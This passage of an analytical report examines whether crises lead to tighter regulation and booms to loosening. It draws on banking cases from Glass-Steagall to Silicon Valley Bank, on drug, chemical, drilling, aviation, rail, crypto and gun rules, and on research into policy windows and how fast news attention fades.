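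Banner's claim that all the English regulation of that century followed price declines is overstated, unless the Bubble Act is classed as company law. Elsewhere he acknowledges that some crashes brought no new rules and some rules came without a crash. His survey supports the claim that crises bring reregulation, but it covers only how rules begin, so it leaves open whether they weaken afterwards.

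### Glass-Steagall, 1933 to 1999

The Glass-Steagall Act is the usual American example of a law passed in a crisis and largely repealed in a later boom. The name most often refers to the provisions of the Banking Act of 1933 that separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which issue and trade securities. Congress repealed the core of these provisions in November 1999, four months before the Nasdaq stock index peaked. Dagher compares this with the repeal of the Bubble Act at the height of the 1825 boom, though he doubts that the American repeal contributed much to the boom in technology shares.

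The Federal Reserve had already weakened Glass-Steagall's separation of commercial and investment banking before Congress repealed it in 1999. In 1987 the Fed began to let bank groups own firms that dealt in otherwise forbidden kinds of securities, if that business brought in no more than 5 percent of the firm's revenue. It raised the limit to 10 percent in 1989 and 25 percent in 1996. In 1998 Citicorp merged with Travelers, an insurance group that owned a large investment bank, and the combined company could stay together only if Congress changed the law. A forecaster who counted only statutes would therefore have dated the loosening about twelve years too late. The repeal came at the top of a boom, but the loosening began in the year of a stock market crash and continued on either side of a recession.

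### Dodd-Frank and Silicon Valley Bank

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on July 21, 2010, almost two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. According to the polls that Dagher cites, more than 60 percent of Americans approved of the bill that year. The act ran to nearly 2,300 pages and required 390 further rules, so agencies still had to write much of the reform. In *Turning a Blind Eye*, Wilmarth (2013) reports that they had missed 175 of the 279 deadlines that had passed by June 2013, which he blames largely on pressure from the financial industry. By the end of 2015, agencies had finished 267 of the 390 rules and had not yet proposed 83.

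Congress made its main attempt to weaken the Act after the economy had recovered. In June 2017 the House passed a bill to remove core parts of the Act, but the Senate never passed it. The narrower law that raised the threshold for strict supervision to $250 billion took effect in May 2018, after more than a dozen Democratic senators voted for it. The Federal Reserve could still apply the stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion, but in 2019 it exempted most of them from the heavier requirements.

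Silicon Valley Bank benefited from the change. It had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had invested much of its deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and most of the deposits were above the insurance limit. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank failed that weekend and First Republic in May. In dollar terms, these were three of the four largest bank failures in American history.

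It is unclear how much the loosening contributed. In April 2023, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published its own review, which blamed the bank's managers, supervisors who saw problems but acted too slowly, and the lighter rules and supervision after 2018. The review estimated that under the old rules, the bank would have had about 9 percent fewer easily sold assets than the rules required in December 2022. But the Federal Reserve's main stress scenarios in those years assumed that interest rates would fall in a crisis, so more frequent stress tests would probably have missed the bank's biggest weakness.

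The response to the bank failures of 2023 fits the cycle badly. In July 2023 regulators proposed raising the capital that large banks must hold by about 16 percent overall. The banks campaigned hard against the plan, and in September 2024 Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced a weaker version that would raise capital by about 9 percent for the biggest banks. When he left the post in February 2025, neither version had been adopted and Congress had passed no banking law in response. In November 2025, under new leadership, regulators lowered the leverage requirement for the largest banks, which sets a minimum level of capital against all assets regardless of their risk. The change took full effect in April 2026, so on this measure the largest banks face looser rules than they did when Silicon Valley Bank failed.

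Even so, banking regulation has not gone back to where it was in 2007. By 2025 the largest American banks held roughly twice as much high-quality capital, relative to the risk of their assets, as in early 2009. Both crisis laws lost some provisions and kept others.

| Provision | What became of it |
|---|---|
| **Banking Act of 1933** | |
| Ban on affiliation between commercial and investment banks | Congress repealed it in 1999 |
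| Ban on deposit-taking banks underwriting most corporate securities themselves | Still law |
| Caps on interest paid on savings | Regulators phased them out by 1986 |
| Ban on interest on checking accounts | Dodd-Frank ended it in 2011 |
| Federal deposit insurance | Still law, with a much higher limit |
| **Dodd-Frank Act of 2010** | |
| Automatic stricter supervision of banks above $50 billion | Congress raised the line to $250 billion in 2018 |
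| Duty to move certain risky derivatives out of insured banks | Congress repealed most of it in 2014 |
| Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit | Still law, but looser since 2018 |
| Clearing of standard derivatives through central clearing houses | Still law |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Congress cut its funding limit by almost half in 2025 |

### What the statistics show

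Dagher also tested statistically whether crises lead to tighter rules. He used the World Bank's surveys of bank regulators to compare just over 100 countries in 2011, after the global financial crisis, with the same countries in the 2001, 2003 and 2007 surveys. The more a country's banking crisis had cost taxpayers, the more it tightened its capital rules and strengthened its supervisors' powers.

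When the test also includes cleanup costs, however, having a crisis went with less tightening of capital rules. A crisis lowers a country's score on the capital index by 2.9 points, and each percent of GDP in cleanup costs raises it by about 0.1. These estimates imply that a country with a crisis tightened more than a country without one only if the cleanup cost more than about 30 percent of GDP. Ireland's did, but the cleanup in the United States cost less than 5 percent. For supervisors' powers, the threshold is only about 7 percent, and the negative effect of a crisis is too uncertain to rely on.

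One likely reason is that countries without a crisis also tightened their rules. Governments negotiated the post-2008 capital standards internationally, so a crisis in New York or Dublin led to stricter rules in countries whose banks had done fine. Another is that a government with weak banks may hesitate to demand more capital from them. The cost result may also explain part of the muted response in 2023. Regulators covered every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank and recovered the money through a special fee on other banks, so taxpayers did not pay.

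Abdul Abiad and Ashoka Mody (2005), in *Financial Reform*, built an index of financial liberalization in 35 countries between 1973 and 1996 and examined which events moved it. Banking crises set liberalization back, as the cycle predicts, but balance-of-payments crises, in which a country runs short of foreign money, spurred it. The kind of crisis evidently matters, perhaps because it determines which policy gets the blame. They also found that early reforms made later ones more likely. Over the period, countries mainly moved toward freer markets, though banking crises interrupted the trend. That need not contradict a cycle, since 23 years is too short to see one that takes half a century.

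Scandals may be a better trigger to study than crashes, because there are many more of them. The European Corporate Governance Institute describes research that identified over 2,000 episodes of corporate scandal in 26 countries over more than 200 years. Scandals tended to come before regulation, but regulation also tended to come before further scandals. The researchers take this as a reason to doubt that the rules work. Another possible explanation is that new rules create new offences and give investigators more power to uncover old ones. There were on average 4.2 scandals and 2.4 regulatory episodes a year before 1970, and 33.1 and 14.7 afterwards, which looks more like accumulation than a cycle.

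Enforcement can rise and fall even when the statutes don't change. Canadian securities enforcement increased after the 2008 crisis and decreased in later years, according to research published on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law's blog (2018).

The evidence conflicts on the other half of the cycle, the claim that loose rules help to cause crises. *Regulation, financial crises, and liberalization traps* (Marchionne, Pisicoli and Fratianni, 2021) studied 138 countries from 1996 to 2017 and found that the risk of a crisis was highest at a middling level of strictness and lower where rules were very loose or very strict.

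Their explanation is that when a country with strict rules lifts a few of them, its banks are allowed to take risks but have only a few risky assets to choose from, so they bet heavily on those. If the country keeps liberalizing, banks can spread their money more widely and the danger falls. Better institutions reduce the risk at any level of strictness. This fits Dagher's suggestion about Sweden only loosely, since Sweden had a severe crisis anyway. If the curve is right, loosening is dangerous mainly for countries that start out strict, and a lightly regulated country that tightens halfway after a crisis would make another one more likely.

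The weak point of the study by Marchionne and colleagues is its measure of strictness, which is 100 minus a country's score on the Financial Freedom Index of the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favours free markets. Countries score lower on the index for many kinds of government involvement in finance, so a state that owns the banks and steers their lending can look as strict as one that makes private banks hold a lot of capital. Marchionne and colleagues chose the index because no consistent international data exist on specific rules such as capital requirements. Among earlier studies that used other measures, some linked tighter restrictions on banks to more fragile systems, while others linked stricter capital rules to fewer bad loans. The curve is a reason for caution about the claim that deregulation causes crises, but it is not strong enough to replace that claim.

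### The problem of choosing crises

Dagher picked his ten episodes because they ended in spectacular crashes. This weakens the claim that loosening regulation leads to crises, since he doesn't compare them with periods of loosening that ended without a crash.

Looking only at crashes cannot show whether loosening the rules is a useful warning sign. Suppose that 10 of 100 five-year periods in various countries ended in a crash, and that governments had loosened the rules in nine of those ten. If they had also loosened the rules in 45 of the 90 quiet periods, then 9 of the 54 periods with loosening would have ended in a crash (17 percent), compared with 1 of the other 46 (2 percent), and loosening would be a useful warning sign. But if they had loosened the rules in 81 of the 90 quiet periods, 10 percent of periods would have ended in a crash whether governments loosened the rules or not.

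The second possibility is plausible for recent decades. Rich countries deregulated finance from the 1980s and developing countries followed in the 1990s, and seven of Dagher's ten crises came after 1980. Marchionne and colleagues cite an earlier finding that liberalization came before about 70 percent of banking crises, but this again leaves open how often liberalization was not followed by a crisis.

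The ten cases are also not independent. Ireland, Spain and the United States crashed in the same global crisis after years of cheap credit, so there are closer to eight independent cases. Much of the literature Dagher used was also written after the crash by people trying to explain it, and in hindsight almost any ambiguous decision can look like loosening. In the mid-2000s, for example, the SEC let large investment banks use a method of calculating capital that allowed more borrowing if they volunteered for its supervision. Dagher counts this as deregulation, and many economists agree, but defenders of the programme point out that it brought previously unsupervised firms under supervision.

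This selection is less of a problem for the claim that crises lead to tighter rules, because a sample of crises is the right place to start when testing it. But the crises in this sample were among the largest in history, so it probably overstates how much rules tighten after an ordinary one.

Dagher wrote in January 2018 that the United States was entering a deregulatory phase. Congress loosened Dodd-Frank four months later, and events since the forecast offer a small test of the pattern without hindsight. If every large crisis leads to reregulation, the bank failures of 2023 should have done so, but regulators weakened and then abandoned the proposal that resulted. Two events prove little, but they suggest that a forecaster should expect much less tightening from a crisis that the authorities contain within a few weeks than from one on the scale of 1929 or 2008.

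## Do other industries show the same pattern?

Crises bring new rules in other industries too, but less reliably than in finance. A toxic train derailment in 2023 led to almost no new federal rules. What happens to the rules afterwards also varies more than in finance. The drug safety law that followed a mass poisoning in 1937 is still in force, while rules for chemical plants have changed direction with each new president since 2017.

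Research on crises and regulation tends to leave out crises that changed nothing. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) complained that scholars commonly say new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals, but hardly anyone had tested this. The book *Policy Shock* (2017) has ten case studies of regulation after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. Its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), acknowledges that the cases were typically ones where some change followed, because the aim was to learn how rules change, not whether they do. The chapter mentions Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that may have changed little, and the Acid Rain Program of 1990 as a reform that needed no crisis.

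Selecting failures as well as successes makes it easier to see what separates them. The share of successes in such a sample is not a base rate, because it depends on how many of each the researcher picked.

### Drug safety: tightening that lasted

In the autumn of 1937, an American company sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections, dissolved in the poison diethylene glycol. The law did not require toxicity tests, and the company had tested the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, reports that officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons made. Those six gallons killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the rest only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained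 alcohol, and selling it as a "solution" would have been legal.

A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since 1933. According to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, the official report on the deaths presented them as avoidable and as a reason to change the law. Congress then redrafted the stalled bill and passed it eight months after the first deaths. Because of the disaster, the redraft added a section requiring manufacturers to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

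An earlier poisoning had changed nothing. In 1930, during Prohibition, thousands of Americans lost the use of their legs after drinking "jake", a high-alcohol ginger extract that two Boston dealers had adulterated with an industrial chemical. According to the article *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*, a victims' association claimed 30,000 members and asked unsuccessfully for federal compensation. The two dealers received fines and probation, and one later went to prison. Neighbours and even some victims thought the drinkers had brought it on themselves.

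Jake probably had more victims. The public's sympathy for poisoned children may have made the difference, but Congress also had no bill pending in 1930, and two cases cannot separate these explanations. Carpenter and Sin make a similar point about the whole literature, in which researchers often observe that a law followed a crisis without showing how the crisis caused it.

The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mainly in Europe and Australia. Few American children were affected because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had used the 1938 law to keep the drug off the market. When the story broke in the United States in 1962, it led Congress to revive another stalled bill, which had begun as an effort to lower drug prices. The resulting amendments, passed that October, required companies to show that a drug works and to get the FDA's explicit approval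 before selling it. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative but was unsafe in pregnancy.

Both requirements are still law. Congress added to them in 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx was withdrawn, by letting the FDA demand new safety studies of drugs already on sale. But in 1992 Congress had let drug makers pay fees toward the cost of reviews in exchange for deadlines. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that the political scientist Daniel Carpenter traces flaws in the review system to that law. The FDA has also relaxed what it accepts as proof. It traditionally expected two good clinical trials, but a 1997 law allowed it to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 new drugs were most often approved on the basis of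 one study.

In February 2026 two senior FDA officials announced that the agency would normally require only one trial (Al-Faruque, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, 2026). Draft guidance issued in June leaves the statute and regulations unchanged but makes one trial plus confirmatory evidence, formerly the exception, the default (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026). By the usual statistical test, an ineffective drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial by luck and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. The confirmatory evidence, such as results for similar drugs, has to make up the difference. On December 1 the FDA was again under an acting commissioner, and some analysts expect it to go without a permanent one for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, *Sara Brenner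 again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, 2026).

The FDA has had the authority to keep drugs off the market for 88 years, but its evidence requirements for companies have loosened. This loosening did not require a boom, and its supporters have mostly argued that patients were waiting too long for treatments.

### Chemical plants and offshore drilling: rules that change with the president

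On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertilizer warehouse in West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. The federal workplace safety agency had last inspected the site in 1985. That August, President Obama ordered agencies to review their rules on dangerous chemicals, and in January 2017, a week before he left office, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a stricter version of its accident-prevention rule. Plants that had an accident would have to get an outside audit and investigate the root cause, and some industries would have to consider safer technologies.

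Congress took no part in this, so the next administration could undo it alone. The EPA under President Trump postponed the rule by almost two years. In August 2018 a federal appeals court struck down the delay, but in late 2019 the EPA repealed most of the new prevention requirements. Under President Biden, the agency restored many of them in 2024 and added others. In March 2025, with Trump back in office, it announced it would reconsider the 2024 rule.

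The rule also fit the accident poorly, because ammonium nitrate was not on the EPA's list of covered chemicals and neither the 2017 nor the 2024 version added it. In 2016 federal investigators concluded that someone had set the fire deliberately. That finding remains disputed, but opponents of the rule used it to argue that the explosion was no reason for new safety rules. Their argument would have been harder to make against a rule on storing ammonium nitrate.

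Offshore drilling has a similar history, although the accident was far more prominent. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. The agency that oversaw safety also collected the government's drilling revenue, and the Interior Department split its work among three new bodies. In 2016 the department issued detailed requirements for blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency, which had failed in the accident. The Trump administration loosened those requirements in 2019, and the Biden administration restored some of them in 2023. On his first day back in office in 2025, Trump ordered agencies to review every rule that might burden domestic energy production.

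The House passed a drilling safety bill in July 2010, but the Senate never did. Congress also did not raise the $75 million limit, set by a 1990 law, on what an oil company owes for economic damage from a spill, which does not include cleanup costs. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, a presentation from the *Policy Shock* project, raised the possibility that the response to Deepwater Horizon had been limited or cosmetic. That is too harsh if one counts the more than $60 billion that the spill cost BP, the well's majority owner. This cost probably frightened other drillers more than any rule did. The limit on damages does not apply to gross negligence, and BP had waived it anyway.

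In both industries the rules swung back and forth without new accidents to explain the changes. They tightened in 2023 and 2024 because the other party held the White House. This mechanism differs from fading attention and makes it easier to forecast when rules will weaken. If an agency adopts a rule late in one administration over the other party's objections, the rule is likely to last until the other party wins the presidency, plus the year or two that a repeal takes.

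### The Boeing 737 MAX: checks that went back to the manufacturer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' own employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft. A law enacted on October 5, 2018, pushed it to delegate more. Twenty-four days later a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had triggered flight-control software that forced the nose down. Before the first crash, Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed.

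Of all these cases, the Boeing 737 MAX fits the cycle best. Oversight loosened in good times, a disaster with an identifiable culprit followed, and Congress then passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, forbids companies to pressure them, and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the airworthiness certificate that clears each new MAX for flight.

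The government has since relaxed some of this. The 2020 Act gave Boeing two years to get new aircraft certified before a stricter standard for cockpit alerts applied. Two more versions of the MAX missed that deadline, and Congress lifted it for them in December 2022 on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements. In September 2025 the FAA began to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some aircraft again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. Boeing had once agreed to plead guilty to fraud, but the Justice Department decided not to prosecute, and a judge dismissed the case in November 2025.

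The FAA had begun to relax its oversight when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024. Nobody died, but the FAA limited Boeing's production to 38 MAX aircraft a month, and raised the limit to 42 only in October 2025. It became strict again after a much smaller accident probably because the two crashes had made people quicker to believe the worst of Boeing. The renewed delegation is partial, since the main duties in the 2020 Act are still law. It covers the inspection of finished aircraft, while the crashes came from a flawed design.

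### Rail and crypto: little tightening, or a law the industry wanted

On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Three days later officials released and burned the vinyl chloride, a toxic gas, from five tank cars, and a black cloud rose over the town. Nobody died in the derailment, but about 2,000 people had to leave their homes.

Within a month of the derailment, Ohio's senators, Democrat Sherrod Brown and Republican J. D. Vance, introduced a bill together. It would have raised fines and required two-person crews and more sensors to detect overheating wheel bearings, the fault behind the derailment. A Senate committee approved it 16 to 11 that May, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it expired with that Congress in January 2025.

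Regulators did issue two relevant rules in 2024, one requiring two-person crews on most trains and the other requiring railroads to give emergency services electronic information about hazardous cargo. But the government had proposed the crew rule in 2022, before the derailment, and Congress had ordered the cargo rule in 2015. Neither rule was a response to the derailment unless the accident sped it up, which is hard to establish. Ohio passed its own crew requirement, and the railroads sued, arguing that federal law pre-empts it.

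The crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, about $8 billion short of what it owed customers. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his trading firm use their money, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison. The crisis had a clear culprit and around a million creditors. For two years, regulators responded with enforcement. The SEC sued the exchanges Coinbase and Binance in June 2023, but under new leadership it dropped both cases in 2025.

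Congress passed its first major law on crypto, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. The law covers stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of tokens and publish what they hold. These requirements tighten regulation of companies that had few federal rules before. However, the industry, which had spent heavily on the 2024 elections, lobbied for the law. The law gave stablecoins legal recognition and exempted those that comply from securities law. It doesn't address exchanges lending out their customers' money, the practice that brought down FTX. A broader bill that does cover exchanges, which the industry also supported, passed the House in the same week.

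The European Union adopted comprehensive crypto rules in May 2023, but its negotiators had agreed on them in June 2022, more than four months before FTX failed. A forecaster who counted every law passed after the collapse as reregulation would have recorded two cases, but FTX had little influence on the EU rules, and lobbying did more than the collapse to produce the other law.

The first phase of the cycle, loosening rules in good times, is also missing here. Few rules on crypto exchanges existed to loosen during the boom, and the same was true of untested drugs in 1937. In a new industry, loosening usually means not writing rules in the first place.

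### Mass shootings: a shock that loosened the rules

All these cases rest on the assumption that a disaster makes regulation stricter, if it changes regulation at all. The best statistical evidence to the contrary comes from American gun laws. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws in the 50 states between 1990 and 2014, and 169 mass shootings from 1989 on. It includes shootings that killed at least four people in one incident unrelated to other crime, with at least three victims who were neither relatives nor partners of the attacker.

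Luca and colleagues compared states that had a mass shooting with all other states, before and after the shooting. Their model allows for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes in a given year, and each state's own trend. The comparison works only if the timing of shootings is close to random. They tested 32 economic, demographic and policy variables and found that only unemployment predicted a shooting. They also assigned imaginary shootings to states at random, and the method found no effect beyond what chance would produce.

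Eight hired readers classified summaries of the laws to determine whether each law tightened or loosened gun control. Two readers classified each summary without knowing which state or party it came from. They agreed only 52 percent of the time, so the analysis of direction uses just the 37 percent of laws that both readers classified as tightening or both as loosening.

State legislators introduced 15 percent more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting in their state, or about 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death raised the number of bills by 2.3 percent. By a rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting had as much effect on the number of bills as 125 ordinary gun homicides. Legislators also introduced more bills after shootings that received more television coverage, but coverage rises with the number of deaths, so the study cannot separate the two effects.

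The effect of shootings on gun laws depended on which party controlled the legislature. The number of laws that loosened gun restrictions rose by 115 percent under Republican control, while there was no significant change in either direction under Democratic control. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on laws that tightened restrictions, except after shootings with ten or more deaths, when both parties tightened them. That exception is based on only 11 cases.

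The 115 percent increase probably amounts to about one additional law, since the analysis of direction covers a little under one law per state per year, tightening and loosening combined. The estimates for tightening are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. And because the model removes changes common to all states in a given year, it would not capture the effect of a shooting that changed laws across the country.

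Later events have been more mixed. After a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, the state's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 and let courts take guns from people they judged dangerous. The same law created a programme to arm school staff, which the legislature extended to classroom teachers in 2019. In 2022 a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, helped produce the first major federal gun law in almost thirty years. Poliquin told the UCLA Anderson Review that he expected better-organized advocates of gun control to be more prepared with specific policies after each shooting than in the past.

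Even so, the main finding matters for forecasting because a shock raises the number of proposals much more reliably than it determines whether they tighten or loosen regulation. Legislators who already think that regulation makes a problem worse can treat a disaster as a reason to regulate less, as some did when they proposed to arm teachers.

### What separates the cases

In his 2014 presentation, Balleisen listed conditions that make a response significant instead of cosmetic. It helps if the government has already put work into a stalled reform, if the harm is severe and has clear villains and victims, and if people think the same thing could happen to them. A persuasive account of what went wrong and a series of similar events also help.

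Severity explains much of why some disasters led to new laws and others didn't. The sulfanilamide poisoning and the 737 MAX crashes each killed more than 100 people and led to federal laws aimed at the cause. West, Deepwater Horizon and East Palestine each killed 15 people or fewer, and Congress passed no comparable law after any of them. But severity doesn't explain why thalidomide changed the law after harming very few Americans, or why jake didn't after harming thousands.

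Whether a bill is already waiting is probably the easiest condition for a forecaster to check before a crisis. One was waiting in 1938 and 1962, but not in 1930. A waiting proposal is not enough, however. Unions had long demanded two-person train crews, and the proposal still failed in Congress. A second crash seems to have mattered for the 737 MAX, which the FAA let keep flying after the first. Similarly, Congress was still considering a mild bill after Enron until WorldCom followed. Yet the United States had decades of mass shootings before the federal law of 2022, which suggests that repetition does little when the two parties disagree about the remedy.

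Reform is even harder when it needs the consent of rivals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews scholarship on the years after the atomic bomb, when governments seriously discussed giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan, apparently because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Congress, which needed no rival's consent, put the technology under federal control within the United States in 1946.

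The kind of response also varies. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener, 2014), a presentation from the same project, lists possible responses including stricter standards, replacing officials, demanding more information, raising penalties, reorganizing agencies and delegating tasks to private companies. Some of these can look like reform without tightening regulation. The outcomes below are for the United States.

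| Crisis | Harm | Main response | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adulterated ginger extract, 1930 | Thousands paralysed | Fines and one prison term | No reform followed |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | More than 100 deaths | Safety evidence before sale, 1938 | Still law, and stronger since 1962 |
| Thalidomide, 1962 | Thousands of birth defects, mostly abroad | Proof that a drug works, 1962 | Still law, but a 2026 draft makes one trial the default |
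| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 deaths and an 87-day spill | New agencies; blowout preventer rule, 2016 | Looser in 2019, partly restored in 2023, open to review since 2025 |
| West, Texas, 2013 | 15 deaths | Accident-prevention rule, 2017 | Mostly repealed in 2019, restored in 2024, under reconsideration from 2025 |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | 346 deaths | FAA control of aircraft certificates; statute, 2020 | Statute mostly intact; Boeing issues some certificates again |
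| FTX, 2022 | About $8 billion missing | Prosecutions and SEC lawsuits | SEC dropped its main exchange cases; stablecoin law the industry wanted, 2025 |
| East Palestine, 2023 | Chemical fire and evacuation | Bipartisan Senate bill | Expired in January 2025 without a floor vote |
| Mass shootings, 1989 to 2014 | 169 shootings | 15 percent more state gun bills the next year | Twice as many loosening laws under Republican legislatures; no clear tightening |

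## How long does the chance for reform last after a crisis?

News coverage of a disaster usually drops sharply within two weeks, but Congress has passed major laws up to 22 months after the crisis that prompted them. Attention helps put a reform on the agenda. After that, the outcome depends more on whether someone has a workable bill and how much time Congress has left.

### Problems, policies and politics

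The idea of a policy window comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which examined how the US federal government decides what to work on. Kingdon thought that noticing a problem, finding possible solutions and choosing one happen separately and in any order, and he described them as three streams, as Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016).

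The problem stream contains all the problems that compete for officials' attention. Officials have time for only a few, and a focusing event can push one to the top of the list. Kingdon thought even a big event has little lasting effect unless it reinforces a worry people already had.

The policy stream contains proposals that researchers, congressional staff and interest groups circulate and revise for years until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to adopt them. Many proposals are older than the problem they end up addressing, because their advocates wait for a problem that suits the solution they already favour.

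The politics stream includes the public mood, pressure from interest groups, and who holds office. Sometimes only a change of government gives officials a motive to act.

A window for reform opens when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together. When sulfanilamide poisoned people in 1937, a bill was already waiting and the public was sympathetic. Neither was true during the ginger extract poisonings of 1930. Cairney and Zahariadis write that most windows close before anyone can use them. The Commons Library, a website for campaigners, lists several reasons drawn from Kingdon. The problem may seem to be fixed, a key person may leave, or no single proposal may emerge as the favourite. If the first reason is right, a token response can end the chance for substantial reform.

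Kingdon's framework is popular but vague. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and they acknowledge the criticism that researchers define its main terms differently. The framework is also hard to use for forecasting, because a window is much easier to see after a law has passed. Someone who says a window is open should name evidence that others could look for and fail to find, such as a bill with sponsors from both parties or a scheduled committee vote.

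### How quickly attention fades

Coverage of the Virginia Tech shooting, which left 33 people dead in April 2007, made up 51 percent of the news that the Pew Research Center tracked that week. A week later it made up 7 percent, and a week after that it had almost vanished. According to Pew's *100 Days of Gushing Oil*, coverage of a West Virginia mine accident that killed 29 people in 2010 fell from 17 percent to 3 percent in a week. Coverage of the Haiti earthquake that year fell more slowly, from 41 percent to 3 percent by the sixth week. The Deepwater Horizon spill was the main exception, making up 22 percent of the news over 100 days, probably because the oil kept flowing for most of them.

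Newer data show a similar pattern. Lugos and Gruppi (2026), in *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events*, collected 126,602 online articles about 12 American shootings, attacks and natural disasters between 2019 and 2025. Coverage peaked on the fifth day and returned to its baseline after ten days. The baseline is the rate at which unrelated articles appeared, about 3 percent of the total per day, compared with 8 or 9 percent at the peak for the events. A story back at baseline therefore still got about a third of its peak coverage. In the stories about violence, the word "legislation" became prominent only around day 30, when most readers had probably moved on.

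Views of Wikipedia articles also fall quickly and then slowly. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) finds that the decline slows 10 to 11 days after the peak for every type of event studied, and that views rise a little again at the first anniversary.

It is less clear that worse disasters hold attention for longer. *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (2016) found that the number of deaths in an aircraft crash did not predict how fast interest in its Wikipedia article faded. But *Hurricanes and hashtags* (2020) reports that use of most hurricane hashtags on Twitter halved within a day or two, while the most discussed storms, such as Harvey and Sandy, had a second phase in which use halved only every few weeks. Politicians can also sometimes extend attention. Hurricane Joaquin stayed in the news because a governor and the Obama administration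 fought over the size of the recovery package.

The length of news coverage doesn't predict legislation very well. The Virginia Tech shooting left the news within three weeks, but Congress still passed a law to improve the records used in background checks on gun buyers. President Bush signed it almost nine months after the shooting. A version of the bill had been before Congress since 2002. The Gulf spill dominated the news for 100 days, but no law on drilling safety followed.

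### Which events change agendas, and which change the law

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied this gap between attention and law. He uses the term "potential focusing event" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention a disaster will attract. By his definition, such an event is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful to a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

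Birkland's 1997 book *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil along the Alaskan coast in 1989, and outrage at the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. Its harm was hard to see, and the politics of nuclear power were already bitterly divided.

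Division can also explain why school shootings get onto the agenda but don't often change the law. DeLeo, Taylor, Birkland and colleagues (2021) point out in *During Disaster* that on divisive issues each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem, partly to crowd out the other side's. They also cite research suggesting that a window for reform usually opens only after repeated experience of the same problem, sometimes in neighbouring places.

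DeLeo and colleagues mainly study COVID-19. They conclude that it was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, since experts had expected a pandemic and the harm spread across the whole world over months. But they also find that it profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the press. Slow harms can therefore get attention too, though they may not do so in the same way. DeLeo and colleagues add that a new law does not prove that officials have learned anything, because many laws passed after disasters mostly send more money to existing programmes.

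### How long Congress has taken

The table shows how long after each crisis the president signed the first major federal law passed in response. It also lists four cases that produced no comparable safety law.

| Crisis | Federal statute | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks, September 11, 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act, October 26, 2001 | 1.5 |
| Enron's bankruptcy, December 2, 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 30, 2002 | 8 |
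| Sulfanilamide deaths, October 1937 | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 25, 1938 | 8 |
| Exxon Valdez spill, March 24, 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, August 18, 1990 | 17 |
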